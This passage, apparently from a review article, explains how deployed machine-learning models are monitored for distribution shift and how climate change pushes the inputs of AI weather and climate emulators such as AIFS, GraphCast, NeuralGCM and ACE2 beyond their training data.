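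Later methods try to do without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M. The model's last layer represents many slightly different versions of the model. For each batch of inputs, D3M finds the version that disagrees most with the average prediction, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with batches of familiar data. On hospital records from later years, where accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few alarms. With batches of 50, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images from other hospitals and 74% in a new collection of photographs. On heart-disease records, it detected 69%, but results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

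In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains a copy of the model's output layers to reverse the model's predictions on a new batch while staying correct on familiar cases with known outcomes. These aims conflict when the batch is familiar, but less so when the model is unsure about the batch. The error on the known cases then ends up unusually low, which triggers the alarm.

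The team compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 datasets. Seven had harmful shifts, which reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven had shifts labeled harmless. MMD detected six of the harmful shifts in at least 91% of trials, but it also raised an alarm in every trial on five of the harmless ones, including one where the model became 9.4 points more accurate. CALD, counting the better of two models for each dataset, detected six harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four harmless ones. It almost always raised an alarm on two other harmless shifts, but one of these reduced accuracy by 4.4 points and would have counted as harmful under a slightly lower cutoff. The team also chose one of the settings using data with known shifts, and a real user may not have such data.

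Monitors of this kind can't be perfect, because the loss of accuracy depends on how many of the new inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, and those areas can't be located exactly without outcomes. They also can't detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that monitors without any true outcomes need hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration. Their method uses a second model to guess most of the outcomes and a few true outcomes to correct the bias in those guesses. In one image test, the error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their alarm came at about step 760, compared with about step 800 when using the true outcomes alone.

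### Tracking forecast errors

Weather and demand forecasters can monitor their errors directly because they learn the outcome within hours or days, whereas a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis. Suppose the operator's RMSE on hot days used to be 60 MW, but the spread of air conditioning now makes its forecasts for those days 150 MW too low on average. The average error over four independent days would normally have a standard deviation of 30 MW, so an average miss of 150 MW over four hot days would be clear evidence of a shift. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) recommends monitoring errors for demand forecasts at delivery companies, partly because one series of forecast errors is easier to follow than many series of inputs.

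Errors also rise when the weather is harder to predict, so it helps to compare a model with another one. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) evaluated two AI weather models, FCN3 and GraphCast, from 2016 to 2022. Both had their largest errors in 2020, after their training periods, but ECMWF's physics-based model also did worst that year, and errors fell again afterwards. The study found no significant difference between training years and later ones, but with only about five later years from one region, it could have detected only a fairly large decline in accuracy.

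If a forecaster tests the errors every week with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Conformal test martingales limit this risk by accumulating evidence like winnings from a series of bets. Each day, the software computes a p-value, the share of past misses at least as large as the new one. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied each day by 1.5 − p, so it grows when p-values are small. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average factor is 1. Twelve days in a row with p = 0.02 would multiply the stake by 1.48¹², or about 110. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches c times its starting value without a real change is at most 1/c. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring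 continues.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two such monitors together. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the prediction errors. When the first detects a mild covariate shift, the software gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which can prevent an unnecessary alarm from the second. If the second still raises an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the reweighting to correct. If the second raises an alarm and the first does not, concept shift is more likely. On bicycle-rental data, the alarm came on average 190 observations after the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, compared with 603 for an earlier method that tracked errors with a similar guarantee against false alarms. With a looser guarantee that limits only how often false alarms occur on average, the methods were about equally fast.

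These guarantees require the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a martingale on five real series, including weather, electricity use and traffic. It raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, although its nominal limit would have allowed about seven. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial scores. The researchers did not claim that the real series were free of shifts, but the whole system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. Part of the problem was that each forecast covered 96 steps and overlapped almost completely with the next. An alarm also made the system adapt faster, which increased one model's largest squared error on the weather series about twelvefold. A false alarm that automatically changes the model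 may therefore do more damage than a missed shift.

Tracking a model's errors doesn't work when the outcomes arrive too late. A projection for 2070 can't be compared with that year's weather until it is too late to prepare. Good forecasts for next week don't show that the projection is reliable, because they test the model in today's climate. A demand forecaster may also have to wait, since air conditioners installed in October will affect few errors before the next summer.

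Rare events also provide too few errors to detect a shift reliably. Suppose the RMSE doubles from 60 to 120 MW on the hottest 1% of days and stays at 30 MW on all others. The overall RMSE then rises only from about 30.4 to 32.2 MW, which is easy to mistake for chance. Tracking the hottest days separately helps, but there are only three or four a year. If the errors are normal and independent, an RMSE estimated from three days has a standard error of about 40%. Ten years of such days reduce it to about 13%, but the model may have changed several times by then.

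### Using old records under a new distribution

If the shift is a covariate shift, the operator can estimate the new error before any outcomes arrive by importance weighting, which weights the old errors by p_use(x)/p_train(x). Shimodaira introduced these weights for fitting models. With weights of 4 for hot days and about 0.84 for the others, the weighted old errors predict the rise in RMSE from 30 to 37 MW. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can supply the weights. If the old and new windows are the same size, an ideal classifier gives a hot day an 80% chance of being new, and the weight is the odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4.

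The weights make the old records less informative because a few days count for much more than the rest. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 680 for 1,000 recorded days, of which 50 are hot. Larger weights can make the records even less informative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare group of inputs becomes 21 times as common. Some guarantees then become as weak as if there were only 1/21 as many records, although most weights are close to 1.

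Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set an interval around its forecast. The operator takes the absolute errors on held-out days and finds the value that 90% of them don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of days. The forecast plus or minus this value will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time if the new day is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This holds for any model, although a bad one will have wide intervals.

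*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each past miss its importance weight before finding the 90% point. Suppose the misses follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 28 MW on cooler days and 60 MW on hot ones, and the original interval extends about 49 MW above and below the forecast. Once hot days make up 20% of the year, it covers only about 85% of outcomes, and the weighted method widens it to about 57 MW to restore 90%. That 90% is an average over all days, and the wider interval still covers only about 66% of outcomes on hot days, compared with about 96% on cooler ones.

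Both methods require the old data to cover the region where the new inputs fall. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the condition formally: any set of inputs with zero probability in the old data must also have zero probability in the new data. Otherwise, as at 41 °C, there are no past misses to weight.

With exact weights, conformal prediction would give some warning before that point, because the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide if the new day's own weight makes up more than 10% of the total. With 1,000 held-back days, this happens when the new kind of day is more than about 111 times as common as before. But the operator has to estimate the weights, and a classifier trained on days up to 35 °C may give a 41 °C day the same weight as any other hot day, which is 4. The interval would then extend 57 MW either side of the forecast. That is wide enough in the city where the forecast is 30 MW too high,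 but not in the one where it is 120 MW too high.

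## How climate change moves the inputs

Reweighting old records works only while new inputs fall where the records already have data. As the climate warms, more inputs fall outside that data. The rate depends on the variable, the place, and how rare the value used to be.

### A small rise in the average

Suppose daily summer temperatures in the grid operator's city have followed a normal distribution with an average of 26 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The hottest day on record, at 35 °C, is three standard deviations above average. The chance of a day at least that hot is 0.135%, so with 92 days per summer it happens about once in eight summers. If the average rises by 3 °C and nothing else changes, 35 °C is only two standard deviations above the new average. The chance rises to 2.28%, about 17 times as high, and a typical summer has about two such days.

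| Temperature | Chance per day before | Chance per day after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 26 °C | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| above 32 °C | 2.28% | 15.9% | 7 |
| above 35 °C | 0.135% | 2.28% | 17 |
| above 38 °C | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 43 |

The ratio grows with temperature because the normal curve falls more and more steeply in its tail. Nearly 98% of summer days are still below 35 °C after the change, so the demand model's average error could stay about the same.

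A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the support does not change in this example. In principle, the operator could correct for the shift with importance weights, which would be about 12 for a day at 35 °C and 33 for a day at 38 °C. But although the new climate produces a day above 38 °C every eight summers, the old climate produced one only about once in 340 summers, and the records contain none to weight.

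Daily temperatures vary so much that warming takes decades to raise them by one standard deviation. Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, analysed 187 European weather stations from 1976 to 2005. Daily maximum temperatures rose by 0.047 °C per year, and the standard deviation for a given calendar date was 3.4 °C, so a rise of one standard deviation would take about 72 years. Averages over a month or a large region vary less, so the same warming amounts to more standard deviations. Even a rise of 0.22 standard deviations is enough to double the frequency of three-sigma events. PreventionWeb's *Unprecedented rise of heat and rainfall extremes in observational data* reports that the land area affected by three-sigma heat roughly doubled compared with the decade before, while the world warmed by only 0.25 °C. The underlying study, *Increasing heat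 and rainfall extremes now far outside the historical climate* (Robinson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), describes some of the new extremes as virtually impossible without human-caused warming.

Estimates for the far tail depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. In the example, a day above 41 °C would still occur only once in 340 summers after 3 °C of warming. If the standard deviation also grew from 3 to 3.5 °C, such a day would occur about once in 36 summers. Wergen and Krug found no clear trend in the standard deviation of European daily maxima. But *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) discusses simulations of the hottest five days of the year in the Pacific Northwest, where a growing standard deviation made it noticeably more likely that a record would be broken by a wide margin.

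### How often records fall

In an unchanging climate with independent years, each of the first n years is equally likely to be the hottest, so year n is a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the temperature distribution. For year 40 this is 2.5%, so a weather station with a separate record for each of the 365 calendar dates should have about nine record highs that year.

Warming gives later years an advantage. For a normal distribution whose average rises by v degrees per year, Wergen and Krug derive the approximation

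P(record in year n) ≈ 1/n + (v/σ) × (2√π/e²) × √(ln(n²/8π))

where σ is the standard deviation. In the European data v/σ is 0.014, so for year 40 the second term is 0.014 × 0.48 × 2.04, or about 0.014. The probability rises from 2.5% to about 3.9%, and the station sets 14 records that year instead of nine. The formula agreed well with the actual records in the 30-year data. It stops working when n approaches σ/v, about 70 years in this case, after which the record rate levels off at a constant value.

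All-time heat records have increased by a larger factor. Fischer and colleagues estimate that all-time daily heat records on land were about 4.1 times as common in 2016–2024 as they would be in an unchanging climate, while cold records were about half as common. One likely reason is that the hottest day of the year varies less from year to year than the temperature on a given date. Global averages vary even less. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet that one of the next three years would be the hottest in a century, and 1990 itself broke the record. The odds would have been about 5% without warming, but Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 75% that accounts for warming and the similarity of neighbouring years.

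Faster warming makes record heat more frequent. Fischer and colleagues expect record heat at the end of the century to be 15.7 times as likely under high emissions as in an unchanging climate, but only about 2.9 times as likely under low emissions, which is less than today's ratio. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021) similarly found that the chance of breaking records by a wide margin depends on the rate of warming, not the level reached.

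For a model with fixed training data, the amount of warming matters too. If the climate warmed by 3 °C and then stabilised, new temperature records would become rare again, but every summer would still bring days outside the range of the training data. Suppose a model trains on 40 years of data with v/σ = 0.014, and warming continues at the same rate. In the thirtieth year after training, the temperature on a given date would have about a 9% chance of exceeding every training value for that date, compared with 2.4% in an unchanging climate.

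Even a record temperature may resemble the training data. A temperature of 26 °C may be a record for 20 April but ordinary for July, and if a model receives only the temperature, without the date, its training data already includes many such days.

### Other routes out of the past range

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each °C of warming. If relative humidity stays the same, 3 °C of warming multiplies the amount of vapour by 1.07³, an increase of about 22%. This makes heavier rain possible, and Fischer and colleagues report that daily rainfall records are over 40% more frequent than in an unchanging climate. Warm air also expands, which raises the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, normally around 5.5 kilometres. Weather models commonly use this height as an input, and it can drift upwards even where the day's surface temperature is ordinary.

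Variables can also form new combinations while each stays within its own past range. The sun's height depends on the date, not the climate, so a 26 °C day in April combines July's temperature with spring sunlight. The training data of a model that uses both variables may not include that combination. Ecologists began studying such combinations before machine-learning researchers did. In *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007) examined future climates unlike any that exist today. Because climate largely determines where species can live, they warned that these new climates could bring together species that do not live together now.

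Carbon dioxide leaves its past range more completely than any weather variable. In many climate simulations it is a boundary condition, a value that the user supplies and the model does not compute. Over the years that the AIFS training data cover, its average concentration rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 418 in 2022. It rises almost every year, so a new annual record is nearly certain, and an analyst has no past year with a similar concentration to weight more heavily.

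### Covariate shift or concept shift

The same laws govern air motion, heat and radiation in a warmer climate. Climate change would therefore be a covariate shift for a model that received everything that affects the outcome. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *No Epoch Like the Present*, a study of climate emulators.

Real models receive only part of this information, such as averages over large grid boxes. A change in something that affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs causes concept shift. For example, plants take in carbon dioxide through leaf pores that also let water escape, and many plants open these pores less when the air contains more carbon dioxide. Suppose a river basin receives 800 mm of rain a year, of which 500 mm evaporates, mostly through plants, and 300 mm reaches the river. If evaporation falls by 5%, the river receives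 325 mm, or about 8% more. A model that predicts river flow from rain and temperature would then predict 25 mm too little in a year when both inputs looked ordinary. The real effect may be smaller, because extra carbon dioxide also helps plants grow more leaves, which use more water.

Clearing a forest can change river flow in the same way. *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic of low-frequency, regime-dependent atmospheric reorganisation* (2025) cites environmental and hydrological models that lost accuracy as land use and observing systems changed. The paper also treats climate change as a cause of concept shift, because the statistical relations behind simple forecasts change with the atmosphere's average state and circulation. This is consistent with the argument from physical laws, because simple forecasts use few inputs and so leave out more of what affects the outcome.

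The modeller could add carbon dioxide as an input to the river model, just as the grid operator could add the share of homes with air conditioning. But each new value would be higher than any in the training data, so the model would have to extrapolate. Carbon dioxide has also risen so steadily that it is almost a stand-in for the date. If farmers gradually drew more water from the same river, the model could fit the resulting decline in flow to carbon dioxide and keep predicting further decline after the farmers' use stopped growing.

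Another option is to choose inputs that change less with the climate. The amount of water vapour in the air will exceed its past range, but relative humidity will mostly stay between 0 and 100%. *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* (2024) uses the term "climate-invariant" for methods that learn a relation that holds across climates. The review also describes transfer learning, in which an analyst trains a model on the current climate, then retrains it on a small amount of data from a warmer one. These data have to come from simulations, so the retrained model can inherit the simulations' errors.

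### Testing for a shift since 1979

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether climate change has already caused a detectable shift in ERA5. They averaged monthly surface air temperature, 500-hectopascal height, total water vapour above each point, and precipitation over the globe, which gave four numbers for each month. They then compared the months of 1979–1988 with those of four later periods, ending with 2019–2025, using permutation tests with the energy distance, the maximum mean discrepancy and a third measure. The p-values fell as the periods became more recent, and they concluded that climate change has caused a significant and growing shift.

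The tests shuffled single months, which are not independent because an El Niño can warm the globe for most of a year. This makes the p-values hard to take literally, but there is plenty of other evidence that the global average temperature has changed.

It is less clear that the shift matters to an emulator, because the global average can leave its past range while most local states remain within theirs. Averaging removes most local variation, so a small change is easier to see. At a place where temperatures on a given date have a standard deviation of 3.4 °C, a rise of 1 °C is only about 0.3 standard deviations. If the globe consisted of 400 independent regions like this, their average would have a standard deviation of 3.4/√400, or 0.17 °C, and the same rise would be almost six standard deviations.

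The local states may also resemble past states elsewhere. Many emulators process one column of air at a time and train on columns from many places, so an unusually warm day in Paris may look like an ordinary one in Madrid. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* used the Mahalanobis distance to make this kind of comparison for simulated ocean conditions. Between 1800 and 2000, only 3.7% of locations developed a climate moderately different from any in the ocean in 1800, and none developed an extremely different one.

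The overlap may not last. The same study estimates that under high emissions, 95% of the ocean surface in 2000 had a climate extremely different from any that will exist in 2100, compared with 35.6% under moderate emissions. The ocean becomes more acidic almost everywhere as it absorbs carbon dioxide, so there may be no matching region left. These figures compare long-term climates, and the figures for single days could be quite different.

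The choice of variables also affects the result. *Spatial scale affects novel and disappeared climate change projections in Alaska* found that since the last ice age, climates had disappeared from 33.6% of the state when measured by maximum temperature, but from 2.9% when measured by water deficit. Likewise, a day in Paris and a day in Madrid might have the same temperature and humidity but differ in sunlight or soil moisture.

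The ERA5 test therefore supports the claim that the distribution of global conditions has changed, but not the claim that a typical local input is new. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues acknowledge that data with more detail in space and time could reveal local effects that their averages hide. The objection is weaker for an emulator that takes the whole globe as one input, because no month in 1979–1988 had so many warm places at once. Over a six-hour step, though, the weather at a place depends mostly on conditions nearby.

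### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Since simulations of the future may be wrong, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose testing emulators across seasons instead. They borrow the idea from emergent constraints, a method that uses present-day observations to narrow climate projections. For example, measuring how much the ground warms when snow melts in spring helps scientists estimate how much long-term snow loss will add to global warming. Similarly, a network that has learned physical relations from winter data should still work in summer.

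To test this, the team trained 200 small neural networks of different designs to predict monthly precipitation at a grid point from its temperature, 500-hectopascal height and water vapour. Each design went through two experiments:

- **Seasonal shift:** training on one season from all years and testing on the opposite season.
- **Climate shift:** training on all months of 1979–1988 and testing on those of 2019–2025.

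After excluding networks that had failed to learn the task, the team checked whether designs with small errors in the seasonal experiment also had small errors in the climate experiment. Errors in the two experiments had a significant positive correlation in three of the four regions, which covered the tropics and the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. In the fourth, the climate shift affected the errors too little to separate good designs from bad ones.

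This is useful evidence because the later period consists of real data from a warmer climate. But some designs may be better overall, so an ordinary test on familiar data might rank them almost as well. The experiment also covers only one prediction task with three inputs, and its networks were much simpler than the emulators in use.

The seasonal shift is also larger than the one from climate change, and it depends on the region (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner, 2026, conference poster, *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*). A network trained only on winter has to extrapolate to summer, whereas a real emulator trains on every season and has to handle somewhat hotter summers than before. An emulator that fails the seasonal test could therefore still cope with moderate warming. Passing the test doesn't rule out failure in a much warmer climate, because the summers in the test have already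 occurred.

### Hybrid emulators outside their training season

The team then applied the seasonal test to hybrid emulators, in which a neural network replaces part of a physics-based climate model. Here, the network replaces the part that computes the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the model's coarse grid. The data came from ClimSim, which is based on a ten-year simulation that runs a detailed cloud model inside each grid column. The network has to predict 308 outputs, such as changes in temperature, moisture and wind, from 1,399 numbers describing a column.

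Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested seven network designs, including the five best entries in a public competition. They trained each design separately on each season in each of four regions, with three random starting points, for a total of 336 networks. Each network then made predictions for the three other seasons in its region. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the team divided each error by that of a network trained on the season in question:

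error ratio = error of the winter network in summer / error of the summer network in summer

If the winter network has an average error of 6 and the summer network one of 4, the ratio is 1.5.

For every region, design and group of outputs, the ratio rose on average with the energy distance between the seasons. The correlations were moderate, ranging from 0.21 for networks trained on autumn to 0.57 for the northern middle latitudes. Even at the highest correlation, distance explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio.

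Part of the reason is that the energy distance covers all inputs, while each output depends mainly on a few of them. For radiation at the surface, networks trained on winter did better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from winter overall. The heat radiation reaching the ground depends strongly on the air's temperature and humidity, and spring is closer to winter in both. In some cases the ratio was below 1. For example, networks trained on autumn predicted changes in summer clouds better than networks trained on summer, apparently because the autumn data included nearly the whole summer range.

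The evidence from Stanley-Clamp and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution. They tested only emulators of small-scale processes, and each network was trained on one season, while the versions researchers intend to use are trained on the whole year. The tests also scored single predictions, not simulations in which a network's errors affect its later inputs.

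In another respect, the test may be too easy, because it compares seasons within a simulation of a constant climate. The networks receive the concentrations of ozone, methane and nitrous oxide, but their list of inputs does not include carbon dioxide. More carbon dioxide changes how a column of air with the same temperature and humidity emits and absorbs heat, so for these networks future climate change would partly be concept shift, which the test cannot reveal.

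### Dividing the task by physical regime

The team also looked for designs that hold up better, using a smaller task with 12 inputs and two outputs, the sunlight absorbed by the ground and the heat radiation reaching it from above. They started with a set of physical formulas containing 38 adjustable constants. These formulas treat clear and cloudy skies separately and blend the results according to an estimate of cloudiness α:

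flux = (1 − α) × clear-sky flux + α × cloudy-sky flux

The team then replaced the formulas for the fluxes with four small networks, one for each combination of sky condition and output. Each network received only the inputs relevant to its part. For example, the network for heat radiation under a clear sky used temperature, humidity, pressure and the heat radiated by the ground. The physical formulas still estimated cloudiness. An unfamiliar day might then consist of familiar parts, which the combined model could handle separately.

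The physical formulas' error ratio rose least with distance, but they were the least accurate on the training season. Two ordinary networks, each with about 8 million adjustable weights, were accurate on that season, but their error ratios rose steeply. The combined model, with about 2 million weights, was between the formulas and the networks in both respects. The pattern was the same for all four training seasons.

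A model with a lower error ratio can still have a larger error. Suppose an ordinary network's error doubles from 2 to 4 outside its training season, while the error of the physical formulas rises only from 5 to 5.5. The formulas have the better ratio, 1.1 instead of 2, but the network is still more accurate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix, where one of the ordinary networks remained more accurate than the more robust models in every season. The poster's statement that a 38-parameter model "outperforms large neural networks out-of-distribution" is therefore true of the ratio, but not of accuracy against that network. If the network's errors kept growing faster under a larger shift, the formulas would eventually become more accurate, but the shifts between the four seasons were too small for that to happen.

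## Models run in a climate they did not learn

Researchers can produce a larger shift than the change of seasons by running a trained model in a simulated climate several degrees warmer. They measure the model's errors against a physics-based simulation of that climate. The simulation may differ from the real future, but the comparison shows whether the model still matches the kind of atmosphere it learned to imitate.

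### Early tests with clouds and convection

Two groups published such tests in 2018, both using hybrid climate models with a learned component for clouds or convection. In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it to imitate a conventional formula for convection on a simplified planet covered by water. It used the surface pressure and the temperature and humidity at 21 heights to predict how quickly convection warms and dries the air at each height. The training climate had a global average temperature of about 15 °C, and the test climate was 6.5 °C warmer.

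They measured skill with R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The forest reached 0.82 on new data from the training climate, but in the warm climate it had no skill for convective heating within about 25° of the equator. The climate model that used it greatly overestimated changes in tropical rainfall, and its errors spread to other latitudes.

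The forest's output gave no sign of this. Its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so the heating rates stayed in their usual range. Averaging also ensures that the forest conserves energy and never produces negative rain in any climate, so it would have passed checks for both. The inputs were more informative. O'Gorman and Dwyer looked for the latitude where the average temperature in the warm climate equals the highest average temperature in the training climate. This was 19° near the surface and 24° in the middle of the atmosphere, close to where the skill disappeared. Comparing input temperatures with the training maximum would therefore have flagged most of the region where the predictions were bad.

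A forest trained only on the warm climate worked well in both climates. The middle latitudes of the warm climate resemble the tropics of the cooler one, so its training data already included similar conditions. When O'Gorman and Dwyer trained the forest only on latitudes beyond 25° in the warm climate, it could still predict the cooler tropics, but not the warm ones. As the planet warms, the tropics are the first region to lack similar training examples, because no other region is warmer.

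Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, trained a neural network with about 570,000 weights. The training data came from one year of a simulation, also of a water-covered planet, that ran a detailed cloud model in each grid column. The resulting hybrid model was stable for years in its training climate and closely matched the original simulation. It also worked when the team warmed part of the tropical ocean by up to 3 °C, with temperature errors below 1 °C.

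Then the team warmed the whole ocean surface in steps of 1 °C. At +4 °C the band of strong heating over the tropics blurred, unrealistic patterns developed in the lowest few kilometres, and temperature errors were large, particularly in the stratosphere. A network trained only on the +4 °C climate failed at the poles when run in the cooler climate. A third network, trained on half a year of data from each climate, did well in both and at the temperatures in between. Rasp and colleagues concluded that such a network can interpolate between climates but can't extrapolate much beyond them.

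This network also computed no confidence or novelty score. The team found the errors by running the detailed cloud model at the same ocean temperatures, which is the computationally intensive step the network was meant to replace.

### Ten-day forecasts from 1955 and 2049

AI weather models have a shorter task, since each forecast starts from a given state of the atmosphere. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, tested version 0.2.1 of ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. All three had learned mainly from ERA5 data for years between 1979 and 2018. The team started a ten-day forecast from every day of three years:

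- 1955, about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, with starting states from an extension of ERA5
- 2023, with starting states from ECMWF's analyses
- 2049, about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023 and 2.9 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with starting states from a physics-based simulation

They then compared each forecast with the data set that had supplied its starting state. The average drift in global near-surface temperature, in °C per day, was:

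| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS 0.2.1 | about +0.03 | near 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | about +0.03 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The AIFS warmed the cold year and cooled the warm one, so in both cases it moved towards its training climate. Pangu-Weather cools in every year, but in 2049 it cooled by an extra 0.04 °C per day, the same as the AIFS. GraphCast cooled the land, much like the other two models, but warmed the tropical oceans. These two errors cancel in the global average, which makes GraphCast look unaffected by the 2049 climate.

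Over land, the models' cooling was strongest roughly where 2049 was warmest compared with 2023. All three also cooled the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice. None of them receives sea ice as an input, so they predicted temperatures that suited the more extensive ice of the past, a part of the error that resembles concept shift.

The problem hardly showed in the usual accuracy score, the RMSE. The RMSE in 2049 was comparable to 2023, and for the AIFS it was lower during the first two days. A small bias adds little to a squared error that consists mostly of ordinary weather errors. For example, if a ten-day forecast has an RMSE of 2.5 °C, an additional cold bias of 0.4 °C everywhere raises it only to 2.53 °C.

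The pull is a minor nuisance for users of ten-day forecasts at this level of warming. The grid operator's demand rises by about 30 MW per degree on warm days, so a forecast that is 0.4 °C too cool would lower the demand estimate by about 12 MW. The operator could also estimate the bias from recent forecasts and correct for it. The pull is a much bigger problem for anyone running such a model for months. The AIFS lost 0.4 °C of a 1.5 °C difference from 2023 in ten days, or about 27%. If it kept losing the same share every ten days, half of the extra warmth would be gone after about three weeks. The model would then produce ordinary weather for the wrong climate, which a user could easily mistake for a realistic result.

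The comparison has some weaknesses. The 2049 reference comes from a relative of ECMWF's physics-based model, and AIFS and GraphCast had both received additional training on ECMWF data, which may have helped them match the reference. The 1955 states are less certain because they rest on about 5,000 land observations a day, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 in later decades. To check whether the change of data source explained the cold bias, Rackow and colleagues also started forecasts from 2020 and 2025 in the same simulation. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049, which supports their explanation that the warmer climate causes it.

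The drift was visible only when the average of hundreds of forecasts was compared with a reference that does not exist for the real 2049. The three models are deterministic, so a single forecast has no ensemble spread, and the team did not test a novelty score. The numbers may not hold for newer versions. An earlier AIFS with a different design had an even stronger cold bias, and later ones train on data up to 2022.

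### Climate emulators above a warmer ocean

Many climate emulators receive the sea surface temperature from the user throughout the simulation, which should keep the atmosphere from slipping back to its training climate. A standard test is to warm the whole ocean surface by the same amount. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports such a test of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based calculation of large-scale air motion with a neural network for other processes and was trained only on ERA5. The researchers ran 34-year simulations with the ocean surface 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer and compared them with a physics-based model. They judged the +4 °C results unrealistic. The simulated climate also drifted over time, most clearly at +4 °C but to some extent at +1 and +2 °C.

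Such a drift can reveal a problem even without a reference simulation for comparison. If an analyst adds a constant 4 °C to the ocean, the resulting warming of the air above it should level off within a few years. But the software doesn't flag the drift, so someone has to plot the temperatures to see it.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a fully learned emulator with 450 million weights and six-hour steps. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2* that it accurately reproduces global temperature trends over the past 80 years, but that its responses to separate changes in ocean temperature and carbon dioxide are "not entirely realistic". *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that when the ocean is 4 °C warmer, versions of ACE2 trained only on the historical period warm the air over the ocean slightly and cool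 it over land. A climate scientist would spot this error at once, because land normally warms more than the ocean. But ACE2's precipitation response is surprisingly realistic, so someone who looked only at rainfall might miss it.

One cause is that carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together in the training data. Suppose land warmed by 1 °C while the ocean surface warmed by 0.7 °C and carbon dioxide rose by 80 parts per million. Two rules fit this record equally well:

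- land warming = 1.43 × ocean warming
- land warming = 0.0125 × rise in carbon dioxide

If an analyst warms the ocean by 4 °C and leaves carbon dioxide unchanged, the rule based on ocean temperature gives 5.7 °C of land warming, while the rule based on carbon dioxide gives none. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), versions of ACE2 that receive carbon dioxide appear to rely on its steady rise more than on ocean temperature. A physics-based model warms when its ocean warms, even if carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level.

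The AI Model Intercomparison Project, a recent comparison of emulators, prevented this shortcut by excluding carbon dioxide as an input. The emulators had to reproduce the historical warming from ocean temperature and sea ice alone. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of ACE2 in the comparison, did not properly learn the trend. So an emulator's success in reproducing past warming is weak evidence that it will respond correctly to future warming, at least if carbon dioxide was among its inputs.

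Regional trends are not much better evidence of how a model will perform in a warmer climate. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) found that NeuralGCM matched or outperformed physics-based models on historical temperature trends overall, although it missed the drying of the southwestern United States and South America. Those trends lie within the climate it learned from, so its good results there do not contradict its failure at +4 °C.

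Stanley-Clamp and colleagues object that tests that warm the whole ocean by the same amount are physically unrealistic, because real warming is uneven. An emulator could fail such a test and still handle the next twenty years well. They also report that many emulator studies include no test outside the training distribution, and that most of those that test other climates find some loss of performance.

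### Emulators of emission scenarios

Another kind of emulator predicts monthly temperature and precipitation directly from emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot, without simulating the weather. Its predictions are meant to match what a physics-based climate model would simulate. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, tested three network designs: U-Net, ConvLSTM and ClimaX, a larger network pretrained on many climate simulations.

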